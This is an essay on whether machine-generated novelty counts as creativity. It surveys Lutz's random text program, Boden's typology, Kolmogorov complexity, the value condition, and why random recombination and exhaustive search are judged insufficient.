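# Machine-Generated Novelty and Creativity: Why Random Recombination Is Often Judged Insufficient

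## What the question asks and how machines produce new things

Machine creativity, also called computational or artificial creativity, refers to computers producing stories, pictures, game moves, proofs and other things that would count as creative if a person had made them. Programmers have worked on it since the 1950s. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about whether the machines are themselves creative, and much of the disagreement is about what creativity requires besides novelty.

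In July 1959 Theo Lutz, a student in Stuttgart, wrote what Bernhart, Krause and Hildenbrandt describe in *Re-enactment of the "Stochastic Texts" by Theo Lutz* as [one of the first programs to generate text at random].

 

The program described in Lutz's *Stochastic texts* (1959) used random numbers to choose among 16 nouns and 16 adjectives from Kafka's novel *The Castle*. One result, in English translation, was "Not every look is near. No village is late." With four openings ("a", "every", "no", "not every"), the vocabulary allows 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 sentences. Four ways of linking two sentences give 4 × 1,024², or 4,194,304 pairs (Lutz's article mistakenly gives 4,174,304). The machine printed about 50 of these pairs, and very likely nobody had written most of them before.

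On December 2, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which it credits to an internal research version of its model Claude. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers maps some line into itself, as the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether, similarly, every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with well-behaved lengths and angles) maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude's paper constructs an operator that does not. For *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal version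 of the proof and ran it through three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it.

Someone who seriously wonders whether the proof was creative may not be inclined to call the sentence about the village creative. Newness cannot explain this difference, because both outputs were new.

### Products, processes and persons

The word "creative" can describe a product, a process or a person, as Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). Psychologists often add "press", meaning the creator's surroundings, and *Four PPPPerspectives on Computational Creativity* (Jordanous, 2015) applies all four to machines. Moving from one use to another does little harm when we talk about people, because a creative design usually comes from a creative designer. We need an argument to do the same with machines, since admiring a computer's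 picture is not yet a claim about the computer.

Most definitions of creativity start from the product. The standard definition among psychologists is that something is creative if it is both new and valuable, though some replace "valuable" with "useful", "effective" or "appropriate to the task". They usually credit Morris Stein with first stating it clearly, in 1953, although Runco (2025), in a review of *The Hard Problems of AI*, traces it back more than a century. The definition is less popular among philosophers. Paul and Stokes name one who defends it, with qualifications, and many who challenge it.

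The product view judges creativity by the output alone. Its best-known proponent, the psychologist Teresa Amabile, wrote in 2020 that judges "shouldn't need to know where a product came from" (quoted in *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026). A product counts as creative if the judges find it novel for its domain and fit for its task. In Amabile's experimental method, people who know the domain rate products independently, and a product is creative to the extent that they agree that it is. Her reason is partly practical, as *Human Creativity and AI* (Xie, 2025) notes, because she holds that one can assess a product more easily and objectively than a personality or a process.

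On the process view, it also matters how the output came about. Paul and Stokes imagine that you see a captivating arrangement of stones on a beach and call it creative, then learn that wind and waves put the stones there. You may still find the pattern beautiful, but you can no longer call it creative if creativity requires an agent. In the essay *What is Creativity?*, the computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann describes an employee who knows no Spanish but follows complicated rules, some involving dice, to produce a Spanish poem that readers love. Hertzmann thinks most people would deny that the employee was creative, and computers also only follow instructions.

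I doubt the poem settles much.

A reader could attribute the creativity to the person who wrote the rules, or to the rules and the worker together. Philosophers have long made the second reply to John Searle's "Chinese room", the thought experiment on which Hertzmann modelled his own.

Runco defends the process view with a different argument. Generative AI now makes things that are original and effective, which meets the standard definition of creativity, so Runco concludes that the definition is too broad. Runco adds authenticity (honest self-expression) and intentionality (mindful choice) to it, and suggests calling what machines produce "pseudo-creativity". This argument assumes that machines are not creative, so it gives no reason to anyone who doubts that. Runco's better argument is that psychologists want to explain how creative work happens so that they can foster it, and that studying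 machines would not help them do this, just as a description of how a submarine moves would not teach anybody to swim. This is a good reason for psychologists to study processes, but it does not show that the word "creative" excludes machines.

People do seem to judge creativity differently when they know who or what made the work. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, Stokes and Paul show the reader striking images by an "up-and-coming" artist and then disclose that the artist is a program. They expect readers to keep admiring the images but hesitate to call the program creative. In *The Bias in Creativity Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at the Association for Psychological Science's 2021 convention, Federico Magni reported that people generally judge a product less creative, and think less effort went into it, when an AI produced it. The ratings alone are consistent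 with two interpretations. A defender of the process view can take them as a sign that process is part of the concept of creativity, while Amabile's side can take them as prejudice, as the word "bias" in the talk's title suggests.

### Behaving as if creative and being creative

Searle distinguished weak AI, a computer that behaves as if it thinks, from strong AI, a computer that really does. *Weak and Strong Computational Creativity* (Al-Rifaie and Bishop, 2015) applied this distinction to creativity. In Paul and Stokes's version, a computer has weak artificial creativity if it behaves as if it were creative, by producing things that are valuable and new to it, and strong artificial creativity if it really is creative.

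Paul and Stokes think that several computers have already reached the weak form. Work by Harold Cohen's painting program AARON, begun in the 1970s, has been in the Tate and the Victoria and Albert Museum. David Cope's program EMI composed music in the styles of known composers, including a full-length opera. One can decide such cases from the outputs alone, by comparing them with earlier ones and asking competent people whether they are any good.

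Outputs alone cannot settle the strong question, because different processes can produce the same output. Suppose three machines print the same fine poem. One had it stored, one produced it by drawing words at random, and one worked through forty drafts. Readers could not tell from the poem which machine used which process. A creativity version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if observers take it for a human creator, has the same limit.

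Pearson and colleagues argue that repeated success is one of the most reliable signs of a real ability, and a machine that wrote a thousand good poems could hardly have done so by luck. But the poems would not show whether the machine understood or intended any of them. The strong question is also partly conceptual, because one must decide which process creativity requires before looking for it inside a machine. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, therefore calls it a philosophical question, not a scientific one. On a strict product view, no further question remains, because a machine that reliably behaves as if it were creative meets every requirement for creativity.

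### Four ways of producing something new

Anyone who takes the process view needs to know the processes. Most systems use one or more of four basic methods, often in combination.

The oldest method is for a programmer to write rules that the computer follows step by step. In 1963 the linguist Joseph Grimes built a fairy-tale generator based on Vladimir Propp's analysis of folk tales. *The Living History and Surprising Diversity of Computer-Generated Text*, in The MIT Press Reader, reprints its one surviving story, in which a lion kills a thieving dog and recovers what the dog stole. Rules can also produce results that their author did not foresee. To draw the Mandelbrot set, a computer takes a number c for each point of the plane, starts from zero, and repeatedly squares the current number and adds c. It colours the point according to whether the numbers stay within bounds or grow without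 limit. A few lines of code produce endlessly intricate pictures that, as Hertzmann remarks, nobody could have predicted from the formula.

A programmer can also leave some of the choices to random numbers. Lutz's computer generated them by performing an arithmetic operation on a starting number, taking some digits of the result as the random number, and using the result as the next starting number. The sequence looks patternless, and Lutz checked whether all the numbers came up equally often. But the same starting number, or seed, always gives the same sequence. The computer used each random number to locate a word in its memory. Every noun was equally likely to be chosen, whatever the adjective, so the method did not favour sentences that made sense.

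A search program also scores the options it generates, using a formula, and keeps or develops the best. Given a formula for good sentences, a modern computer could rate all of Lutz's four million pairs and print the winner. Chess and Go have far too many possible games for that, so a program must examine promising lines of play and skip most of the others. Search therefore depends heavily on where the score comes from. In a game it comes from the rules, which determine who has won, but nobody has a comparable formula for poems.

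Today's text and image generators use the fourth method, sampling from a trained neural network. A neural network is a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes in text and outputs a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights start out random, so the scores are useless at first. During training, the computer runs the network on existing text, compares its prediction with the token that comes next, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights reflect a great deal that no programmer wrote down about which words follow which, and in what contexts.

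To produce new text, the computer turns the scores into probabilities, samples one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick lower-scoring tokens. The computer divides each score by the temperature, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to that power, and divides each result by the sum of them all. If the only candidates are three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their chances at temperature 1 are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5, the highest-scoring token's chance rises to 87 per cent and the lowest-scoring token's falls to 2 per cent. At 2, their chances are 51 and 19 per cent. Another setting, Top P, removes the least likely tokens before the draw. Many image generators instead start from random noise, which a trained network turns into a picture step by step.

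Pearson and colleagues describe such settings as letting a model select "less likely (but not random) tokens". Strictly speaking, the draw is random, but training has made some tokens more likely than others. Lutz's program and a language model both use chance, but they differ in what shapes the probabilities. Lutz recognised the importance of this in 1959, when he proposed a table of probabilities for each pairing of noun and adjective, and a further program that would raise the figures for pairings "found to be 'meaningful'". He wrote that such a machine would have "learned" in a certain way.

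### What philosophers add to novelty

Whether loaded dice are enough depends on what creativity requires, and there is no consensus on that. Paul and Stokes find that, among conditions on the process, agency has the most explicit supporters, though still only a handful. The main candidates are these:

- Value: the new thing must be good, or at least good of its kind.
- Surprise: it must be unexpected, in one of the ways that Margaret Boden distinguishes.
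- Direction: it must not be a lucky product of random recombination.
- Selection: something must sort the good variants from the bad.
- Origination: it must come from the maker and not from the maker's programmer, as Ada Lovelace's objection of 1843 implies.
- Learning: the maker must have acquired the skill, a condition on skill that Berys Gaut defends.
- Independence: the maker must not have copied it, which is what Maria Kronfeldner means by originality.
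- Understanding: the maker must show what Gaut calls flair, the condition that Helliwell examines in *Can AI create with flair*.
- Curiosity: the work must spring from the maker's wish to find something out, as Lindsay Brainard argues.
- Intentional agency: the maker must act on intentions of its own.

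## Kinds of novelty, and why value is added to the definition

Newton and Leibniz each invented the calculus. Whoever came second did not produce something new to the world, but it would be strange to call him uncreative for that reason. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, therefore separates two kinds of novelty. An idea has psychological novelty if it is new to the person who has it, and historical novelty if nobody has had it before. Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell*, which introduced the 2004 edition of her book *The Creative Mind*, describes a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl's remark is still imaginative, unless an adult had been suggesting the parts of the comparison to her. Boden thinks psychologists should study psychological novelty because they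 want to know how a person arrived at an idea, which doesn't depend on whether a stranger had it earlier.

Being first is a useful test of creativity only if we specify what someone was first to do. Livingston, in *Explicating 'creativity'*, points out that every event is new in the sense that it has never happened before, and that Erich Segal's *Love Story* was the first best-selling romance by a Yale classics professor. Livingston also compares three high jumpers. Valeriy Brumel set six world records with the familiar straddle technique. Richard Fosbury turned his back to the bar and won Olympic gold in 1968. Debbie Brill, a Canadian, developed a similar jump on her own about two years after him. Brill was creative and Brumel was not, even though his heights were historically new and her technique wasn't. Livingston concludes that what counts is a new means to an end, found without relying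 on knowledge of someone else's. If Brill had heard of Fosbury's jump, forgotten it, and then unknowingly drawn on that memory to "rediscover" it, she would not have been original.

For a machine, "new to it" is more naturally taken to mean that nobody supplied the thing than that the machine has not produced it before. Under the second reading, a program copying out a library would produce something new with each text it copied for the first time. The BACON programs, which researchers began developing in the 1970s, recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from old experimental data. Boden counts these as psychological novelties because the laws were not stored in the programs. However, the programmers had instructed the programs to look for mathematical relationships and to try the simplest first, and Boden allows that the great step in physics may have been to ask whether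 such relationships existed.

Language models are harder to judge. A model trained on much of the written record has almost certainly processed *Macbeth*, so, unlike the girl, it cannot be excused as unfamiliar with the play. Its weights also contain no list of training texts to check. Something like Livingston's forgotten memory, which would be a rare accident in a high jumper, is always possible with a language model.

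### Shuffled cards and random strings

Historical novelty is very easy to produce, although it sounds like the greater achievement. Anyone can do it in a minute or so by shuffling a pack of cards thoroughly. A pack of 52 cards has 52! (52 × 51 × 50 × … × 1) possible orders, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷. If eight billion people had each shuffled a pack once a second since the Big Bang, about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, they would have produced about 3.5 × 10²⁷ orders. If your next shuffle is fair, meaning that every order is equally likely, the chance that it matches any of theirs is about 4 in 10⁴¹. Many real shuffles are too sloppy to be fair, and a new pack shuffled once may well repeat an old order.

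Perhaps the shuffle is new but not *very* new. To say this, we need a mathematical measure of how new something is, such as Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of zeros and ones is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string on a standard computer and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it.

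We can prove this by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The same count holds if the computer can consult every existing book, picture and score. With that library, a short program could print *Macbeth* by pointing to it. A new play in English would need a longer program, though it could still draw on the English in the library. A fresh run of coin tosses would need a program nearly as long as itself. So if we measure novelty by how much of a thing could not have come from what already exists, we must rank noise above every poem and proof of the same length.

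Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, made a similar point about organisation in *Complexity in the Universe*. Kolmogorov complexity, he argues, measures randomness and is highest for coin tosses, which are among the least organised things. He recommends measuring what he calls logical depth, which is roughly the number of steps a computer needs to produce an object from a nearly shortest program. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow because their program, though long, only has to print what it contains. The second million digits of pi look just as random, but a short program can produce them by a long calculation. They may therefore be deep, although nobody has proved it.

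Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could itself be compressed by at least s bits. Any quicker account of the object's origin would therefore involve at least s bits of unexplained coincidence. For s = 20, that is as unlikely as tossing twenty tails in a row, about one chance in a million. Bennett also proved a "slow growth law", by which a fast process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with low probability if it involves chance. Shuffling is a fast process, so it will almost never produce anything deep.

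Depth separates noise from worked-out structure, but it does not measure creativity, and Bennett did not propose it for that. Copying a string hardly changes its depth, so a copy of *Hamlet* is about as deep as the original. A computer could also run a pointless calculation for a year and produce a deep result that nobody wants. And no general method can prove that a shallow object is shallow, for the same reason that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

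### Kant's "original nonsense"

Most psychologists exclude noise from their definitions of creativity by requiring value as well as novelty, and those who defend this requirement often cite Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant describes genius as a talent for producing things for which there is no rule. Kant adds that because "there can also be original nonsense", the products of genius must also be exemplary, meaning they can serve others as models.

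Gaut (2003), in *Creativity and imagination*, develops the remark into an argument. "Creative" is a term of praise, and we value creativity highly. Originality by itself has only a little merit, though Gaut thinks even original nonsense has some because it shows that the speaker's mind is at work. Creativity's value must therefore come mainly from something else. Picasso and Braque count as creative chiefly because their Cubist paintings are good in ways other than being new.

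The best-known attack on this reasoning is Hills and Bird's *Creativity Without Value* (2018). They reply that if original nonsense is not creative, then creativity needs something besides originality, but that something need not be value. They propose imagination instead. On their account, nonsense with no content cannot have come from the imagination, which always represents something, and nonsense with some content may be creative to a very small degree. They also doubt that Kant thought creativity requires value. A few pages later he writes that taste must discipline genius, "clipping its wings", which would hardly be necessary if genius produced only good things.

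Hills and Bird are right about the logic, and it applies equally to the cards. The shuffled pack shows that novelty is not enough, but it doesn't show what is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a more promising argument, which compares "creative" with "progress". Perhaps we call a novelty creative only if it is good, just as we call a change progress only if it is for the better. If so, "creative but bad" should sound like a contradiction.

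### Creative torture and the device that failed

Harmful creativity does not sound like a contradiction. People speak of creative accounting and creative murders, and philosophers' usual example is a torturer who devises new torments. David Novitz denied that such a person could be creative, because he thought creation and destruction exclude each other. Livingston answers that this argument relies on two different meanings of "destructive". The torturer's victim suffers terribly but need not be destroyed, and inventing something in order to do harm is not contradictory.

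One can also keep the value condition but weaken it. In *The value of creativity* (2018), Gaut distinguishes being good from being good of its kind. For example, a new rack may be good as a torture device even though torture devices are bad. Livingston requires only that the new means be effective for its end, whether that end is good, bad or indifferent.

Hills and Bird then imagine a torturer who designs a variation on the rack that kills its victims too quickly to make them suffer much. The device is bad, and it is also bad as a torture device, but they think the torturer may still have been creative in designing it. Their real examples are stronger because they depend less on intuitions about an invented case. Girolamo Saccheri published several failed proofs of Euclid's parallel postulate in 1733. Historians regard the proofs as creative, though they had no useful effect on later mathematics.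 William Herschel discovered Uranus and also believed that the Sun was cool and inhabited. It would be odd to say that his discovery of Uranus and his belief about the Sun came from quite different abilities.

Livingston has a reply to cases like these, though it does not mention the rack. Livingston argues that we call an early flying machine a creative failure because part of it worked. Its wings produced enough lift to get it off the ground, but it crashed because it had no steering. On this view, a chess opening that is new but hopeless is not creative at all. This is plausible for aircraft, but it seems to fit Herschel's inhabited Sun badly, unless some part of that idea worked too.

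Others look for a kind of value that even failures have. Brainard's *What is Creativity?* (not Hertzmann's essay of the same title) discusses Nikola Tesla's "thought camera", which Hills and Bird call worthless. Tesla believed that mental images leave a trace on the retina that could be photographed. He was wrong, but he came to understand how mind-reading would be possible if that belief were true, and Brainard thinks that creative work always brings some gain of this kind in knowledge or understanding. Sánchez-Dorado (2020), in *Novel & worthy*, maintains that creative things are "valuable-in-a-way", by the standards of some community. Leonardo's flying machines, for example, extended earlier studies of flight, although most could never have flown.

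Sánchez-Dorado's version of the value condition is weak, but it still excludes shuffled cards and coin tosses, which may be all we need from it. Brainard's version differs somewhat from the standard definition because it is about the value of what the maker learns, not the value of the product. On this version, a machine would have to be capable of understanding to count as creative, and producing a good poem would not be enough.

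Dropping the value condition would not make it easier to call a machine creative either. Amabile's judges can assess value from the output alone. Hills and Bird replace value with imagination and the motivation to finish what one starts, which are much harder to establish in a machine. Judging whether a machine's output is "good of its kind" is also difficult, because every object belongs to many kinds. Hills and Bird suggest that the relevant kind is usually the one the maker intended. If a machine intends nothing, someone else must choose the kind.

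The chapter *Theories of Creativity* recommends separating the question of what makes a process creative from that of what makes a product creative, which makes much of the dispute easier to resolve. If a torturer creatively designs a rack that does not work, the process is creative but the product is not. Under this distinction, it is reasonable to require value of a product, but that requirement is unlikely to help us determine whether whatever made the product was creative.

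### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden defines creative ideas as "new, surprising, and valuable". To be surprising, an idea must violate an expectation. Improbability alone is not enough, since every order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of one in 8 × 10⁶⁷ and nobody is surprised by the result. Boden distinguishes three kinds of surprise and matches each with a way of producing ideas.

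Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, and it surprises us as a 100-to-1 outsider does by winning the Derby. For example, a physicist compares the atom to the solar system, or a cartoonist draws Ken Livingstone, a mayor of London who kept newts, as a newt. Boden adds that combining ideas creatively is not like shaking marbles in a bag, because even when chance brings two ideas together, we keep the combination only if we find an intelligible link between them. In 2009 Boden considered combinational creativity the hardest kind for computers, because judging which combinations are apt takes an enormous store of everyday knowledge. One of the best programs then available, JAPE, made riddles such as "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." Language models now encode much of the knowledge that such programs lacked.

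The other two kinds depend on what Boden calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking whose elements and rules determine which ideas are possible. Chess, the sonnet and tonal music are examples. Exploratory creativity means finding new ideas within such a space. When Dickens called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", he used a rule of English grammar that allows any number of adjectives before a noun. Readers are surprised to discover this possibility, although the rule had always allowed it. Boden compares this to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map.

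Transformational creativity changes the rules that determine which ideas are possible in a field. Arnold Schoenberg dropped the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key, which made atonal music possible. Nikolai Lobachevsky and others dropped Euclid's parallel postulate and developed non-Euclidean geometry. Boden thinks such ideas cause the deepest surprise because they were impossible under the old rules.

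Where this line falls depends on how one writes the rules down. Lobachevsky's theorems were impossible in geometry if it consists of what follows from Euclid's postulates, but if it consists of what follows from any consistent set of postulates, he explored a space that already contained them. Saccheri had derived some of the same theorems a century earlier, by assuming that the parallel postulate was false and looking for a contradiction. Dickens can likewise be said to have transformed the rules of prose, if we suppose that good prose in his day had an unwritten limit on adjectives.

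Boden accepts that exploration and transformation are not clearly distinct. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so Boden counts small changes as exploration and leaves it to our judgement whether a change is superficial or fundamental. Geraint Wiggins has argued that transformation is exploration at a higher level, among possible sets of rules. Boden replies that transforming alters some of the initial rules, while exploring leaves them all unchanged. This is a good answer when we have a list of the rules, but we rarely have one for human styles.

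### Whether a program can change its own rules

We do have the list of rules for a program, which allows a simple argument that a computer can explore but not transform. It follows its program, so it can never do what the rules make impossible.

The argument leaves out that one part of a program can rewrite another. In 1991 Karl Sims built a system that displayed twelve images at a time, each drawn by its own small program. A person picked one or two, and the system made random changes to the programs behind them, sometimes nesting one whole program inside another. The next images could look nothing like their parents. The rules for drawing changed even though the rules for changing them stayed fixed, just as much about Lobachevsky's brain presumably stayed the same when he gave up the parallel postulate. Because a universal computer can simulate any other, a fixed program that writes and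 runs other programs can in principle arrive at any rules that a computer can follow, though this doesn't establish how long it would take.

Boden also questions whether Sims's images amount to new styles. An artist keeps to a style for a while and explores it, but Sims's system could not do this because the next large change might obscure whatever the viewer had liked. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small numerical changes in a similar system. He got images he could not have imagined that were still recognisably in his style, but the transformations were fairly superficial.

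Howard Pattee and Peter Cariani also objected that a program can respond only to the kinds of input its designers provided for. A simulated creature might evolve better eyes, but never the first eye, unless somebody had put light into the simulation. This may be true of pure simulations. But in 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, at the University of Sussex, reported using an evolutionary program to develop oscillators in real circuits, and one circuit turned out to be a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. Nobody had designed or foreseen this sensor, and it depended on such details as a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in. Boden concluded that genuine transformations do sometimes happen in machines, but doubted that anyone could confidently set out to produce a new sensor this way.

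### Where Boden stood on "really" creative machines

None of this committed Boden to saying that computers are creative. In her 2004 introduction, she assumed for the sake of discussion that they cannot be and asked whether they can at least appear to be, since she was most interested in what computer models could teach us about people. In 2009 she called the question of real creativity "currently unanswerable". She wrote that the answer depends on what meaning is, whether a scientific theory of consciousness is possible, and whether people could ever accept a computer as part of the human moral community. She told even her youngest readers not to expect definitive answers in their lifetimes.

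One critic finds this position anthropocentric, arguing that Boden first defines creativity in a way that AI systems can satisfy, and then reserves "real" creativity for beings with autonomy, intentions, values, emotions and consciousness. The critic would count some non-human agents as creative, and thinks this need not lower the worth of human beings or of what they make. The charge is only partly fair to Boden's 2009 article, which leaves the question open. None of the five requirements mentions human beings, so an animal, and perhaps a machine, might meet them. But the question about the moral community makes a computer's creativity depend partly on whether people are willing to accept it as one of them.

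## Random recombination and exhaustive search

In Part III of Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Gulliver visits an academy in Lagado where a professor has built a machine for writing books. It is a frame twenty feet square, filled with wooden blocks about the size of dice that turn on wires. The professor has written every word of the language, in all its inflections and in no particular order, on paper pasted over the blocks. Forty pupils each turn an iron handle, which rearranges the words. Thirty-six of them then read along the lines and dictate any three or four words that might make part of a sentence to the other four. Working six hours a day, the pupils have filled several large volumes with broken sentences, which the professor means to piece together into a complete body of arts and sciences. He boasts that the most ignorant person could use the machine to write philosophy,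 poetry or mathematics "without the least assistance from genius or study".

Swift evidently expected readers to find this absurd, and they do, but their reasons may differ. The professor thinks he lacks only equipment, and wants public money for five hundred more frames. He would be right if the only problem were that good sentences turn up too rarely. A critic could also object that any good sentence would be an accident, or that the frame has no way to distinguish good sentences from bad ones. We can call these three objections yield, luck and blindness. People tend to confuse them because all three apply to the frame. To separate them, we can ask which would remain if the frame were infinitely fast.

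### Too few good results

A monkey that hits the keys of a typewriter at random forever will almost surely type the works of Shakespeare. This is because, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows for any p above zero, however small.

*A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (Woodcock and Falletta, 2024) calculates how likely random typing is to produce a given text in a limited time. It assumes a keyboard of 30 equally likely keys and a chimpanzee that presses one key a second, day and night, for a working life of a billion seconds (just over 30 years). A particular text of L characters takes about 30ᴸ keystrokes on average, and the chance that it appears within N keystrokes is roughly 1 − e^(−N/30ᴸ). "Bananas" has seven letters and takes about 22 billion keystrokes on average,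 so one chimpanzee has about a 5 per cent chance of typing it in its working life. For "I chimp, therefore I am", which has 23 characters, the chance is about 1 in 10²⁵.

Woodcock and Falletta then imagine 200,000 chimpanzees, about the present population, typing until the heat death of the universe in 10^100 years. They would almost certainly produce the 23-character sentence. Their chance of producing the children's book *Curious George*, which has about 1,800 words, is about 6 in 10^15,043, and their chance of producing the works of Shakespeare is about 6 in 10^7,448,254.

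Any realistic increase in typing speed would make almost no difference to these figures. In that time the chimpanzees would press about 6 × 10¹¹² keys, enough on average to produce one given text of 76 characters, or roughly a line of print. Each further character multiplies the expected number of keystrokes by 30, so typing a trillion times faster would lengthen the text they could expect to produce by only about eight characters.

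The monkeys would be very unlikely to type a good book even if it could be one that nobody has written yet. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English contains at most about 1.3 bits of information per letter. On that figure, there are about 10^4,000 plausible English texts as long as *Curious George*. But there are about 10^15,155 strings of that length on a 30-key typewriter, so only about one in 10^11,000 would be English at all, and most of those wouldn't be worth reading.

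Random recombination produces far more acceptable results when it works on larger pieces. Lutz's program could not print an ungrammatical sentence, because its rules left gaps only for nouns and adjectives. The professor at Lagado also used whole words, and had calculated the proportions of nouns, verbs and particles in books, presumably to stock his frame in the same proportions. In the 1790s a publisher issued a musical game that recombined whole bars of music. It bore Mozart's name, though he may have had nothing to do with it. The player throws two dice for each of 16 bars and looks up the total in a table of ready-made bars. This gives hundreds of trillions of waltzes, nearly all of them acceptable, because whoever composed the bars made sure they would fit together.

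The objection about low yield does not apply to this game, but we still would not call the player a creative composer for throwing the dice. Low yield therefore cannot be the only problem with random recombination.

### Good results by accident

In Berys Gaut's best-known example of luck, an artist knocks over a pot of paint in the studio, and the paint lands on a canvas on the floor and happens to make something beautiful and original. Gaut denies that the result is creative, because it is a product of pure luck. Brainard's *What is Creativity?* makes the same point about a canvas covered in splashes and swirls. You may admire it as a creative work if Jackson Pollock painted it, but probably not if it is a muralist's drop cloth.

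Accidents need not involve anything random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a snowboarder whose tracks, unknown to the snowboarder, form a pleasing new pattern when seen from high above. Such a rider may make every turn deliberately and with great skill. The pattern is still an accident, because the reasons for the turns had nothing to do with how they would look from the air. (Some philosophers conclude from such cases that a creator must intend the result, which takes further argument.)

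A work can involve chance without being an accident in the sense that counts against creativity. Gaut allows an artist to take advantage of luck and, as Helliwell quotes him, regards serendipity as "the skilful use of chance, not pure luck". If an artist accidentally spills paint on a canvas, sees that the spill suggests a coastline, and paints the rest of the picture around it, the picture may well be creative. It is less clear whether the picture is creative if the artist just likes the spill and hangs the canvas on the wall. Picking it out took some taste, though perhaps no more than a visitor to the studio would have needed.

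### An infinitely fast monkey

If the monkeys could type any finite number of keystrokes in a second, the objection from yield would disappear. Good books would still make up the same small fraction of the output, but we could quickly have as many as we liked.

Speed would remove only some of the luck. Someone who buys every lottery ticket is certain to win, but which ticket wins is still a matter of luck. Similarly, it would be no accident that *Hamlet* appeared somewhere in the monkeys' output, but it would be an accident that any particular monkey typed it. Whether luck remains therefore depends on whether we mean the whole process or a single attempt. Gaut's artist, who spills one pot, would be lucky to get a beautiful painting, but a studio that spilled paint on a billion canvases could count on getting a few.

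Even if monkeys typing at random eventually produced great works, somebody would still have to find them. Boden (2004) remarks in *The Creative Mind* that if the monkeys ever typed "To be or not to be", they could not even recognise it as a sentence, "still less as the question". Faster typing would only make the search harder, because there would be more text to sort through. *Hamlet* has roughly 170,000 characters, and each could be wrong in 29 ways, so for every perfect copy the monkeys would type about five million copies with exactly one wrong character. They would also type versions with different plots, such as one in which Hamlet marries Ophelia, and somebody would have to read them all because some might be very good.

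In *Gulliver's Travels*, thirty-six pupils at Lagado read the random word combinations that the professor's frame produces. They check only whether a few words could form part of a sentence, so they keep false fragments as readily as true ones. The professor boasts that his method needs no genius or study, but someone would need them to decide which fragments belong in the complete body of arts and sciences. The five hundred frames he wants would give that person five hundred times as much to read as a single frame.

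### Trying everything in order

Few people would call either random or exhaustive search creative. Since exhaustive search involves no chance, randomness does not seem to be the real fault. Suppose a thief tries to open a padlock with four dials by going through every number from 0000 to 9999. This is certain to work, and if the owner chose the number at random, it takes 5,000.5 attempts on average. Trying numbers in a random order without repeating any takes the same average number of attempts. A thief who guesses at random and forgets which numbers have failed needs 10,000 on average. The orderly thief is faster because he never repeats a failed number, but he has no better idea of where to look.

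Exhaustive search can, in principle, find mathematical proofs. A computer can list all possible strings of symbols, starting with the shortest, and pass each to a program that checks proofs. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first theorem-proving programs in the 1950s, called this kind of method the British Museum algorithm, after the typing monkeys. With unlimited speed, it would find a proof of any theorem that has one. It would have found Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem without relying on luck.

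This seems to leave only the objection that the search is blind, which no longer quite fits because the proof checker separates correct proofs from incorrect ones. It does not separate important theorems from trivial ones, but a mathematician could get round this by naming the theorem in advance. Even a perfect test, however, removes blindness only in judging results. The search still seems blind in what it tries, because it makes no use of its failures. After a string that is one line short of a proof, the computer simply goes on to the next string in the list.

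Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given output, shows precisely why a list of every possible string of a given length contains little information. A program of a few lines can print every string of a million bits, so the whole list has very low complexity, although almost none of the individual strings do. Printing the whole list is much easier than printing one string worth having. The list doesn't help anyone find a particular poem on it, because specifying the poem's position generally takes a number about as long as the poem.

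Boden considers whether a computer could find surprising ideas by exhaustive search. Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON could not produce a one-armed acrobat. A computer that tried every combination of its ideas would eventually produce one, along with a six-armed acrobat like a Hindu goddess and an acrobat with a cabbage for a head and pencil-boxes for feet. Boden admits that cabbage-heads can have a place in art, since Magritte inspired a surrealist photograph of a woman with one, and Arcimboldo painted faces made of fruit and vegetables in the sixteenth century. But an acrobat with a cabbage head, pencil-box feet and the Taj Mahal for a rib-cage probably doesn't belong to any style. The computer would need enough intelligence to recognize the difference, or at least to rate one combination as more interesting than another.

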